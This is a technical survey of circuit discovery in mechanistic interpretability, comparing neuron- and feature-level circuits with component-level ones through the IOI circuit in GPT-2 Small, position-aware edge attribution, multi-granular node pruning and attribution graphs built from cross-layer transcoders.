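# Fine-grained and coarse-grained circuits in neural networks: what each description misses and how the two can be related

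## What is a circuit, and at what scales can one be drawn?

A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers say produces a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does through its internal computations. A language model can contain hundreds of thousands of small units, so researchers must first decide how finely to divide it. A circuit may consist of a few dozen large parts or thousands of small ones, and it may explain one answer to one prompt or a skill that shows up across a thousand prompts. The resulting circuits can differ on which parts matter and whether two behaviours share a mechanism.

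Work on circuits began at a fine scale. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, neuron by neuron and weight by weight. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, and a weight is the strength of a connection between two neurons. They defined a circuit as a subgraph, meaning a set of neurons, or of linear combinations of neurons, together with the weights that link them. In one example, a neuron responds to curves at a certain angle. Simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer excite it if they respond to a similar angle and inhibit it if they respond to the opposite one, so a reader can work out from the weights how the neuron detects curves.

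Small circuits appealed to Olah and colleagues because claims about them can be tested rigorously. Someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights, and the prediction can be wrong. They acknowledged that statements about circuits cover much less than statements about a whole model's behaviour. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break the large statements down into small ones, making circuits an "epistemic foundation" for the field. They gave no procedure for this, though they suspected that recurring patterns, or "motifs", might matter more than individual circuits in the long run.

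Olah later defended the same starting point in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) by comparing a network to a compiled computer program. To reverse-engineer a program, a person has to divide its memory into variables that can be understood separately. Olah argues that larger modules make the program easier to understand, but that without meaningful variables there is little hope of understanding it at all.

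### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit research now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the vector that encodes the token at the start, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

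$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the two contributions of layer $k$. The first comes from attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions: a head assigns weights to the tokens it can see and brings over a transformed mixture of what it finds there. The second comes from the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons. A component is an attention head or a whole MLP block, taken as one unit.

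Because the components' contributions are added together, each one remains available to all later components, not just those in the next layer. Researchers can therefore represent the model as a graph with an edge from each unit to every later unit that can read its output. A circuit in a transformer is a subgraph of this graph. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), states in its definition that the nodes can be components, neurons or features.

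Researchers use features to describe circuits because neurons are often hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detected cars, and saw the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit, that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning one can describe.

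The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using sparse features that then stand in for the block's neurons. Both methods are inexact. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied public sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model, and found that the autoencoders left between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer.

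### Finding and testing a circuit

A competent model completes the prompt "Anna and Tom talked before Anna gave the book to" with "Tom". Activation patching pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs as little as possible but has a different answer, such as "Anna and Tom talked before Tom gave the book to". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then repeats the clean run with one unit's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Tom" over "Anna" falls sharply, the unit matters for this answer. Patching can also target an edge, by sending the replacement value to only one of the later units that take it as input.

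Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its mean over a set of prompts, or to its value on a corrupted input. Zero is simple but arbitrary, since it isn't necessarily a neutral value for the network. Li and Subramani therefore repeated their main experiments with mean ablation, and their conclusions held.

To ablate a circuit is to ask whether the behaviour needs it. Faithfulness concerns the reverse, namely how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher patches everything outside it with corrupted values. A common score is

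$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $L$ measures performance, for instance the gap in probability between the right answer and the wrong ones. A score of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts.

The score is unreliable when its denominator is small. In an example from *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025), the full model scored −0.04 on a multiple-choice question and −0.16 on a corrupted version of it, while a circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.10 on the original. The formula gives 2.15, as though the circuit had recovered the behaviour twice over. The paper's own measure counts deviations from the full model in either direction as errors, and it gives this circuit 0.

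Patching also has the drawback of needing a separate run of the model for every unit. Gradient-based scoring avoids this. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all units. Edge attribution patching multiplies each unit's gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted activations to estimate the effect of patching that unit.

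The estimate fails where the output is locally flat. Suppose the researcher measures how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from the clean one. At the clean prompt that distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero as well and every unit seems irrelevant. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solved this with a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. For a unit $c$ with activation $a_c$, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the score is

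$$\left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial a_c}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the prompts' initial vectors and $m$ is the number of blends; Li and Subramani used five. The number of passes through the model stays small and constant however many units there are, but, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, the method still needs an aligned corrupted version of each prompt.

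Scores for single units also miss some important units because the effects of units do not simply add, and averaging does not fix this. If either of two units is enough to produce an answer, patching one of them changes nothing, so both get low scores even though patching both would make the model lose the answer.

### What "scale" can mean

The word "circuit" covers several choices that researchers can make separately. The most obvious is granularity, the size of the unit. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with 8 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 234 components. Each MLP block has 9,216 neurons, for a total of 239,616. The sparse autoencoders that Li and Subramani used add 425,984 features, of which roughly 100 per layer are active at a typical token. When Li and Subramani keep the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units for a prompt, the circuit has 24 members if the units are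 components and about 24,000 if they are neurons.

A circuit's units can also be larger than components, such as groups of layers or patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against evidence from neighbouring levels. They draw partly on neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters can leave out every neuron that is selective on its own and still decode what task an animal is doing from the remaining neurons taken together, so a study confined to selective neurons would have missed that information.

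Another choice is whether to list a circuit's nodes or its edges. Li and Subramani select nodes and include the connections between them, while Wu and Barez select edges. An edge list is more exact, because 24 components can have up to 276 connections between them and a behaviour may depend on only a few. It also grows much faster as the units get smaller. Gemma 2 2B has at most about 27,000 pairs of components, but about 29 billion pairs of neurons. Published edge counts can exceed the number of pairs, because an attention head has three inputs (its queries, keys and values) and researchers count an edge into each. Counted this way, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 156 components, has 32,491 edges, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 386,713.

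A circuit can also either merge token positions or keep them separate. The same head may do one job at the second "Anna" and another at the final word. Li and Subramani sum each unit's score over all positions, which merges the two jobs into one node. Other methods keep positions separate, such as attribution graphs, which show how active features affect one another on a single prompt. Keeping positions separate preserves the route that information takes through a sentence, but it also ties the circuit to that sentence's wording, since the fifth token of another prompt may play a different role.

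Finally, a circuit can describe one prompt or a whole task. Barez and colleagues call these "query-level" and "task-level" circuits. One way to build a task-level circuit is to average each unit's score over all the prompts and keep the units with the highest averages. Another is to draw a circuit for each prompt and keep the units that appear in, say, at least half of those circuits. Averaging can keep a unit that matters a great deal on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest, which the recurrence rule would drop.

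Averaging over prompts does dilute noise. Wu and Barez tested circuits of up to 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. A task circuit recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance on the whole set, while circuits for single prompts recovered on average less than half of its performance on their own prompt. They attribute much of this gap to the scoring method, so a poor circuit for one prompt is weak evidence that the model has no compact mechanism for that prompt.

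In this report, a micro-circuit consists of neurons or features, often for one prompt, while a macro-circuit consists of components or larger groups, usually for a whole task. Neither term is settled, and both combine the size of the units with the scope of the explanation, which can vary independently. For example, Wu and Barez explain single prompts with circuits of heads and MLP blocks, while Li and Subramani build circuits for whole tasks out of individual neurons.

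### A toy network of twelve neurons

The choice of unit can settle a lot before any experiment begins, as an invented example shows. Suppose twelve neurons lie in three blocks: neurons 1 to 4 in block I, 5 to 8 in block II, and 9 to 12 in block III. Two prompts belong to task A and one to an unrelated task B. Each prompt's answer depends on exactly three neurons.

| Prompt | Neurons used | Blocks used |
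|---|---|---|
| Task A, first prompt | 1, 5, 9 | I, II, III |
| Task A, second prompt | 2, 6, 10 | I, II, III |
| Task B | 3, 7, 11 | I, II, III |

The three circuits share no neurons, so at that scale their consistency across inputs, the degree to which the same units recur in different examples of one task, is zero. A researcher who keeps only neurons that appear in the circuits for more than half of task A's prompts is left with an empty circuit. If the circuits are drawn by block instead, all three are identical and consistency is perfect. But the block circuit has no specificity, meaning that removing it harms task A no more than removing task B's circuit would. Silencing neurons 1, 5 and 9 disrupts one prompt and leaves the other two intact, while silencing the three blocks disrupts everything.

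A reader who sees only the list of neurons could conclude that the model handles the two prompts of task A by different means, although neurons 1 and 2 may do the same job for different words. The list of blocks could lead a reader to think that tasks A and B share a mechanism, when they only use the same blocks.

An intermediate grouping that pairs neuron 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on up to 11 with 12 would avoid both errors in this case. Both prompts of task A would then use the same three pairs, and task B would use the other three. But the pairing works only because someone chose it after looking at the table, and a third prompt of task A that relied on neurons 4, 8 and 12 would not fit it.

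## What does a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks hide?

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which aims to explain how GPT-2 Small does a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom talked before Anna gave the book to" with the indirect object, Tom, rather than the subject, Anna. On sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

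A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any name that appears twice and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do something close to this. They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes to later units. They first looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the logits, then for the heads that those depend on, and so on.

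In the Anna sentence, Duplicate Token Heads at the second "Anna" attend back to the first "Anna" and record its position. Previous Token Heads have also copied the first "Anna" onto the next word, "and", and Induction Heads get the same information from there. At the final "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S for "subject") read this information from the second "Anna" and use it to steer the Name Mover Heads away from both occurrences of the name. The Name Mover Heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name, "Tom", and copy it to the output.

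Two more classes of head fit the procedure less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the right answer's logit, perhaps to reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying only when an experimenter disables the Name Mover Heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit gap fell by only 5 per cent.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced everything in the attention layers outside the circuit with its mean activation over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the gap, 3.10 against 3.56 for the full model. They also applied a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. The two did perform alike when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, but for some sets found by a targeted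 search, the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. The circuit is therefore enough for most of the behaviour, but it doesn't include everything the model can use to produce it.

A circuit this coarse still supports predictions. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when a text repeats both names. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, and the share of texts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Adding a sentence that mentioned the subject again had no such effect.

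The map is much less informative about what happens inside its nodes. The S-Inhibition Heads send two separable signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, but the circuit has a single set of nodes for both. The position signal has the larger effect. Induction Heads are known for continuing repeated text, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how they produce a position signal here. They also left every MLP block running. Removing any single block except the first does little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first destroys the behaviour, so the MLPs contribute something the circuit doesn't describe.

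### What merging positions costs

Each node in Wang and colleagues' circuit is a head at a particular token position, such as the second mention of the subject or the final word. Automatic methods usually merge positions because prompts differ in length. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured how this merging affects edge attribution patching.

Summing an edge's scores over all tokens can distort its ranking in two ways. An edge with a score of 100 at one token and −100 at another totals zero and ranks below an edge whose scores add up to 2. An edge that matters slightly everywhere can also outrank one that matters a lot at a single token. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's edges for IOI and looked at the top 1 per cent. Preventing scores of opposite sign from cancelling changed 17.1 per cent of that list, and scoring each edge by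 its strongest position instead of its total changed 17.5 per cent. Drawing a different sample of prompts changed only about 4 per cent.

Their alternative gives every edge a separate score at every token. It also adds edges between positions, because an attention head at "to" draws on information at earlier tokens. To score such an edge, the method recomputes the head's output with one query, key or value taken from the corrupted prompt and multiplies the change by the gradient at the head's output.

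That still leaves the problem of prompts with different lengths, which Haklay and colleagues solve with a schema. A schema divides every prompt in a dataset into the same sequence of labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could form a span called "subject", and in another prompt "Black Plague" would fill the same span with two or more tokens. The method then builds an abstract graph with one position per span. If $e$ is an edge in that graph, $f_x(e)$ the set of token-level edges it stands for in prompt $x$, and $g_x$ their scores, the score of $e$ over a dataset $D$ is

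$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

After the researcher chooses a circuit in the abstract graph, the method translates it back into token-level edges for each prompt and tests it at that level.

On the greater-than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 Small matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Haklay and colleagues also found gains on IOI, in both GPT-2 Small and Meta's Llama-3-8B, and on prompts that elicit gender bias. Part of the difference comes from how edges are counted. A circuit without positions includes each edge at every token, so its count grows with the length of the prompt even if the edge matters at only one token. The smaller count still reflects a more exact description, because it leaves out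 the copies of an edge at positions where it isn't needed.

A schema is itself a coarse description, and the choice of spans affects the result. Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schemas. On its own, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span, and small circuits built on that schema were less faithful. When they told it which tokens most influenced the model under study, it split the year into two pairs of digits, as a human-designed schema did. Scores within a span are still summed, so they can still cancel. All prompts must also have the same spans in the same order, so sentences that express the same relation with different word order can't be pooled.

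### Several jobs in one head

A circuit that specifies the position still treats the head as a single unit. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) divided the heads of GPT-2 Small into smaller pieces using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads from one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. A head has at most 64 pieces that determine where it attends and 65 that determine what it writes. Ahmad and colleagues learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each piece, with a penalty for keeping many, and replaced the discarded part of each head's output with the corresponding part from a corrupted prompt. On IOI, keeping about 9 per cent of the pieces reduced accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70.

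They then looked at head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), one of the three Name Mover Heads. One direction separates names from actions. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", it has values near +3 for the names and below −4 for "went" and "gave". Another responds to names wherever they occur, often more strongly at the first mention. A third responds almost exclusively to the first token of any text and has counterparts in other heads regardless of the task. So "name mover" seems to describe only part of what this head does. However, the evidence for each role comes mostly from which tokens activate the direction, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes in the model's output.

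### Pruning blocks, heads and neurons together

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) searches for units of several sizes at once, rather than dividing up the heads in a known circuit. It gives each unit an adjustable gate. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has one gate for its attention block, one for its MLP block, 12 for the heads, 768 for the channels inside the heads, 3,072 for the MLP's neurons and 768 for the entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. This makes roughly 55,000 gates in total. The search therefore includes smaller units than Wang and colleagues' circuit, but it uses the same gate for a unit at every token position, whereas their circuit distinguishes between positions.

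The method runs two streams side by side. One processes the corrupted prompt, for instance about a war that began in 1901 instead of 1950. In the other stream, each unit passes on a mixture of the two activations,

$$h_i = m_i\,h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_i)\,h_i^{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $m_i$ is the setting of its gate. At $m_i = 1$ the unit works normally, and at $m_i = 0$ it carries only what it would carry on the corrupted prompt.

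A finished circuit needs gates that are fully open or fully shut, but gradient descent can only adjust quantities that vary smoothly. Haider and colleagues use a standard device for this, the Hard Concrete distribution. During training each gate's setting is random, and the method learns a parameter $\alpha_i$ that makes it lean one way or the other. With $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function,

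$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha_i}{0.66}\right), \qquad m_i = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s_i - 0.1)\bigr)$$

The second formula stretches $s_i$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it, so the gate is often exactly 0 or 1. The gate is nonzero with probability $\sigma(\log \alpha_i + 1.58)$, which varies smoothly with $\alpha_i$.

Training then minimises

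$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\right) + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i \neq 0)$$

The faithfulness term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's and the circuit's next-token probability distributions, which measures how far apart they are. The task term penalises the circuit unless the right answer beats the wrong one by a set margin. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises open gates. Haider and colleagues rescale this penalty so that each size of unit counts equally, so closing the gate on one of the 12 MLP blocks lowers the penalty about as much as closing the gates on 3,072 neurons.

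After training, the method keeps a unit if its gate is more likely than not to be open. Finally, a parent-child rule closes every gate inside a block whose own gate is closed.

Haider and colleagues compared their circuits in GPT-2 with those found by edge attribution patching (EAP), Edge Pruning and DiscoGP. Edge Pruning learns gates for the edges between components. DiscoGP learns gates for edges and for single weights, and sets whatever it removes to zero instead of to a corrupted value. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and gendered pronouns. In the pronoun task, the model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one.

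| Task | Method | Heads removed (%) | MLP blocks removed (%) | MLP neurons removed (%) | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | EAP | 19.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 2.447 |
| | Edge Pruning | 43.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.952 | 0.169 |
| | DiscoGP | 59.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.931 | 6.687 |
| | Node Pruning | 76.4 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 0.958 | 0.466 |
| Gendered pronouns | EAP | 26.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.903 | 0.148 |
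| | Edge Pruning | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.988 | 0.070 |
| | DiscoGP | 13.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.952 | 5.090 |
| | Node Pruning | 77.8 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 0.984 | 0.337 |
| Greater-than | EAP | 21.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.086 |
| | Edge Pruning | 75.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.970 | 0.044 |
| | DiscoGP | 70.8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.615 | 2.812 |
| | Node Pruning | 93.8 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 0.992 | 0.048 |

Node Pruning removes the most units on every task, but the zeros in the table partly reflect how removal is counted. EAP and Edge Pruning do not select individual neurons, and the comparison counts a block as removed only if it has lost all its edges, so a block with one surviving edge keeps all its neurons in the count. Haider and colleagues also compare edges, assuming that all the units left by Node Pruning, their own method, are connected. By this measure, Node Pruning removes the fewest edges of the four methods on IOI (93.7 per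 cent, against 94.8 for Edge Pruning and 98.5 for DiscoGP) but still the most on greater-than.

### What makes a neuron unnecessary?

Haider and colleagues conclude that many of the neurons that component-level methods retain are unnecessary. On IOI, their method removes 73.6 per cent of MLP neurons, but 50 percentage points of that come from removing six of the 12 MLP blocks entirely. It keeps slightly more than half the neurons in the other six. In five of those, it keeps between 1,454 and 1,588 of 3,072 neurons, which looks more like even thinning than the discovery of a few specialised neurons. The greater-than task is a better case for working at the finer scale, because the method also keeps six MLP blocks there but removes about 82 per cent of the neurons inside them.

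What counts as unnecessary also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. Node Pruning and Edge Pruning are almost equally accurate on IOI (0.958 and 0.952), but the divergence from the full model is 0.466 for Node Pruning and 0.169 for Edge Pruning. If these divergences use natural logarithms, the Node Pruning circuit gives the model's likely continuations about 63 per cent of the probability that the model gives them, as a geometric average, and the Edge Pruning circuit gives them about 84 per cent. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference because it only compares two names.

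The Node Pruning circuit may even be better at the task than the full model. It separates the two names by 5.0 logits, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full model on similar sentences. In another IOI run that Haider and colleagues report, accuracy rose to 0.984 and the separation to 7.9, while the divergence grew to 0.644. The task term in the loss rewards a large margin for the right name, so it favors dropping units that lower that name's logit, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do. An explanation of how the model behaves should include such units, even though they aren't needed to get the right answer.

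Removing a neuron here means replacing its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, so whatever the two prompts have in common survives. A neuron that helps the model predict that a name comes next may do the same on both prompts, and the search could remove it without affecting the result. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that these neurons need not carry the difference between the two prompts for the right answer to win.

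A circuit can also omit redundant components. On IOI, Node Pruning shuts off all attention in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. Those layers contain both Previous Token Heads of the original circuit (listed as 2.2 and 4.11 in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024)), two of its four S-Inhibition Heads (8.6 and 8.10) and one of its two Negative Name Mover Heads (11.10). This doesn't prove either circuit wrong. Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads supply the same information by different routes, and a search that penalizes every open gate can reduce its penalty by dropping one route if the other is enough. Wang and colleagues devised the completeness test for this situation, because a circuit with only one of two parallel routes can be perfectly faithful, and neither accuracy nor KL divergence would reveal the missing route.

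On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, Haider and colleagues ran the search from five random initialisations and obtained very similar circuits. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain which heads remain, although all five runs used the same loss and would share any bias it introduces. To measure the effect of removing neurons alone, one would have to hold the heads and blocks fixed and prune only the neurons inside them. The comparison with Edge Pruning can't isolate this effect, because the circuits also differ in their heads, their blocks and the objective that produced them.

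### Searching two scales or relating them

The parent-child rule guarantees that every neuron in the final circuit sits inside a block that is also in the circuit. Any set of neurons would satisfy this rule if the blocks containing them were included. The rule doesn't test whether the surviving neurons together do what the block does, or whether changing them has the same effect as changing the block. Haider and colleagues also note that the gates don't show which surviving units exchange information. Their method searches the scales together but leaves open how an explanation at one scale would translate into one at the other.

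Haider and colleagues interpreted one of their circuits, again for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. It contains 58 of the model's 512 heads, mostly in the later layers. By examining where these heads attend and how they change the logits, the researchers identified some that promote the indirect object and others that suppress the subject, much as in GPT-2 Small. But they assigned these roles to whole heads, and the neurons, which determined the circuit's size, were not part of the explanation.

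*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. The user can score components at one of two levels. The "node" level gives one score to each head or MLP block, while the "neuron" level gives one to each channel of a head and each neuron of an MLP. Neither set of scores is an aggregate of the other. At the neuron level, the user also has to choose what counts as an MLP neuron. By default, it is one of the entries that the block reads from and writes to the residual stream, of which GPT-2 Small has 768 per layer. The alternative is one of the block's 3,072 hidden units, which is what most researchers mean by "neuron".

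The same ambiguity affects Haider and colleagues' headline result, that their method prunes 59.8 per cent more neurons than earlier ones in the least favourable setting. That figure is for the 768 output entries on IOI, while the difference for hidden neurons on the same task is 73.6 percentage points.

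## What does a circuit of individual features leave out?

In Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects, the nodes are attention heads, and finding out what each head passes on takes further experiments. If the nodes are features instead, a reader can often describe what each one stands for, such as the word "digital" or an upcoming letter D. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes a way to draw such circuits as attribution graphs, one prompt at a time. The team applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

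### Building an attribution graph

The method first replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which covers a single block, it has features that read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a_\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}_\ell$ are

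$$a_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ contains the directions the features respond to, $W_{\text{dec}}$ contains the vectors they write, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on feature activity. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, and its normalised error is about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and its normalised error is 21.7 per cent.

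Features that write to many layers shorten the graph, because models often repeat the same information across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP outputs replaced by the transcoder's predictions. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. Still, the two models' predictions differed on about half the prompts, so the replacement model can't be relied on to explain the original's output on an arbitrary prompt.

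Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the error in each predicted MLP output and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head draws on earlier tokens) and the denominators used to rescale activations. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The construction guarantees the match, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

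Freezing these quantities makes the effect of one feature on another's input linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the input to $t$ per unit of $a_s$. To compute $w_{s \to t}$, the method follows what $s$ writes along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and measures how strongly $t$ responds to what arrives. If $a_s$ is 3 and $w_{s \to t}$ is 0.5, the edge adds 1.5 to the input of $t$, and all the edges into $t$ add up to its total input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this linearity to find circuits with one forward and one backward pass. The attention heads are now part of the edges.

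The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The method takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of rescaled weights and $I$ the identity matrix, then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

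gives the influence of each node on every other, summed over paths of all lengths. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This reduces the number of nodes about tenfold while the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20 per cent, and it reduces the number of edges about 500-fold. A pruned graph still often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

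### How a model completes an acronym

Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model writes "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. The attribution graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its initial in the right place, such as "say D_" or "say _A". These activate a "say DAG" feature and also contribute directly to the output. Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already written.

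Most of the labels in this account refer to groups of features. Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts, and "say D_" covers six features. Ameisen and colleagues made these groups, called supernodes, by hand from features that seem to play the same role on this prompt.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every activation in one supernode and measured the effect on the others in the original model. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Some of this agreement with the graph is automatic. The experiments also keep attention frozen, so they will almost always confirm a direct edge. The researchers regard the indirect effects further along a path as the real test.

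"National" has almost no influence in this graph. The model doesn't need to write its initial, but the word might help it work out which words it still has to abbreviate. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" acts mainly by affecting where heads attend. If so, the graph can't show its contribution, because the method fixes the attention patterns before computing any edges.

### Why attention moved the information

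This omission sometimes removes most of the explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces the answer to features on the earlier "Sally", which is correct but doesn't explain why the model picked out that token. A circuit of components explains this better, since it includes the induction heads that attend to "Sally" because it followed the previous "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be considered a step backward in this case.

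Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to address this. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their residual-stream vectors through a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$. The query is the token that is looking for information, and the key is the token it might draw on. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

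$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $i$ runs over the features active at the query and $j$ over those active at the key, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention.

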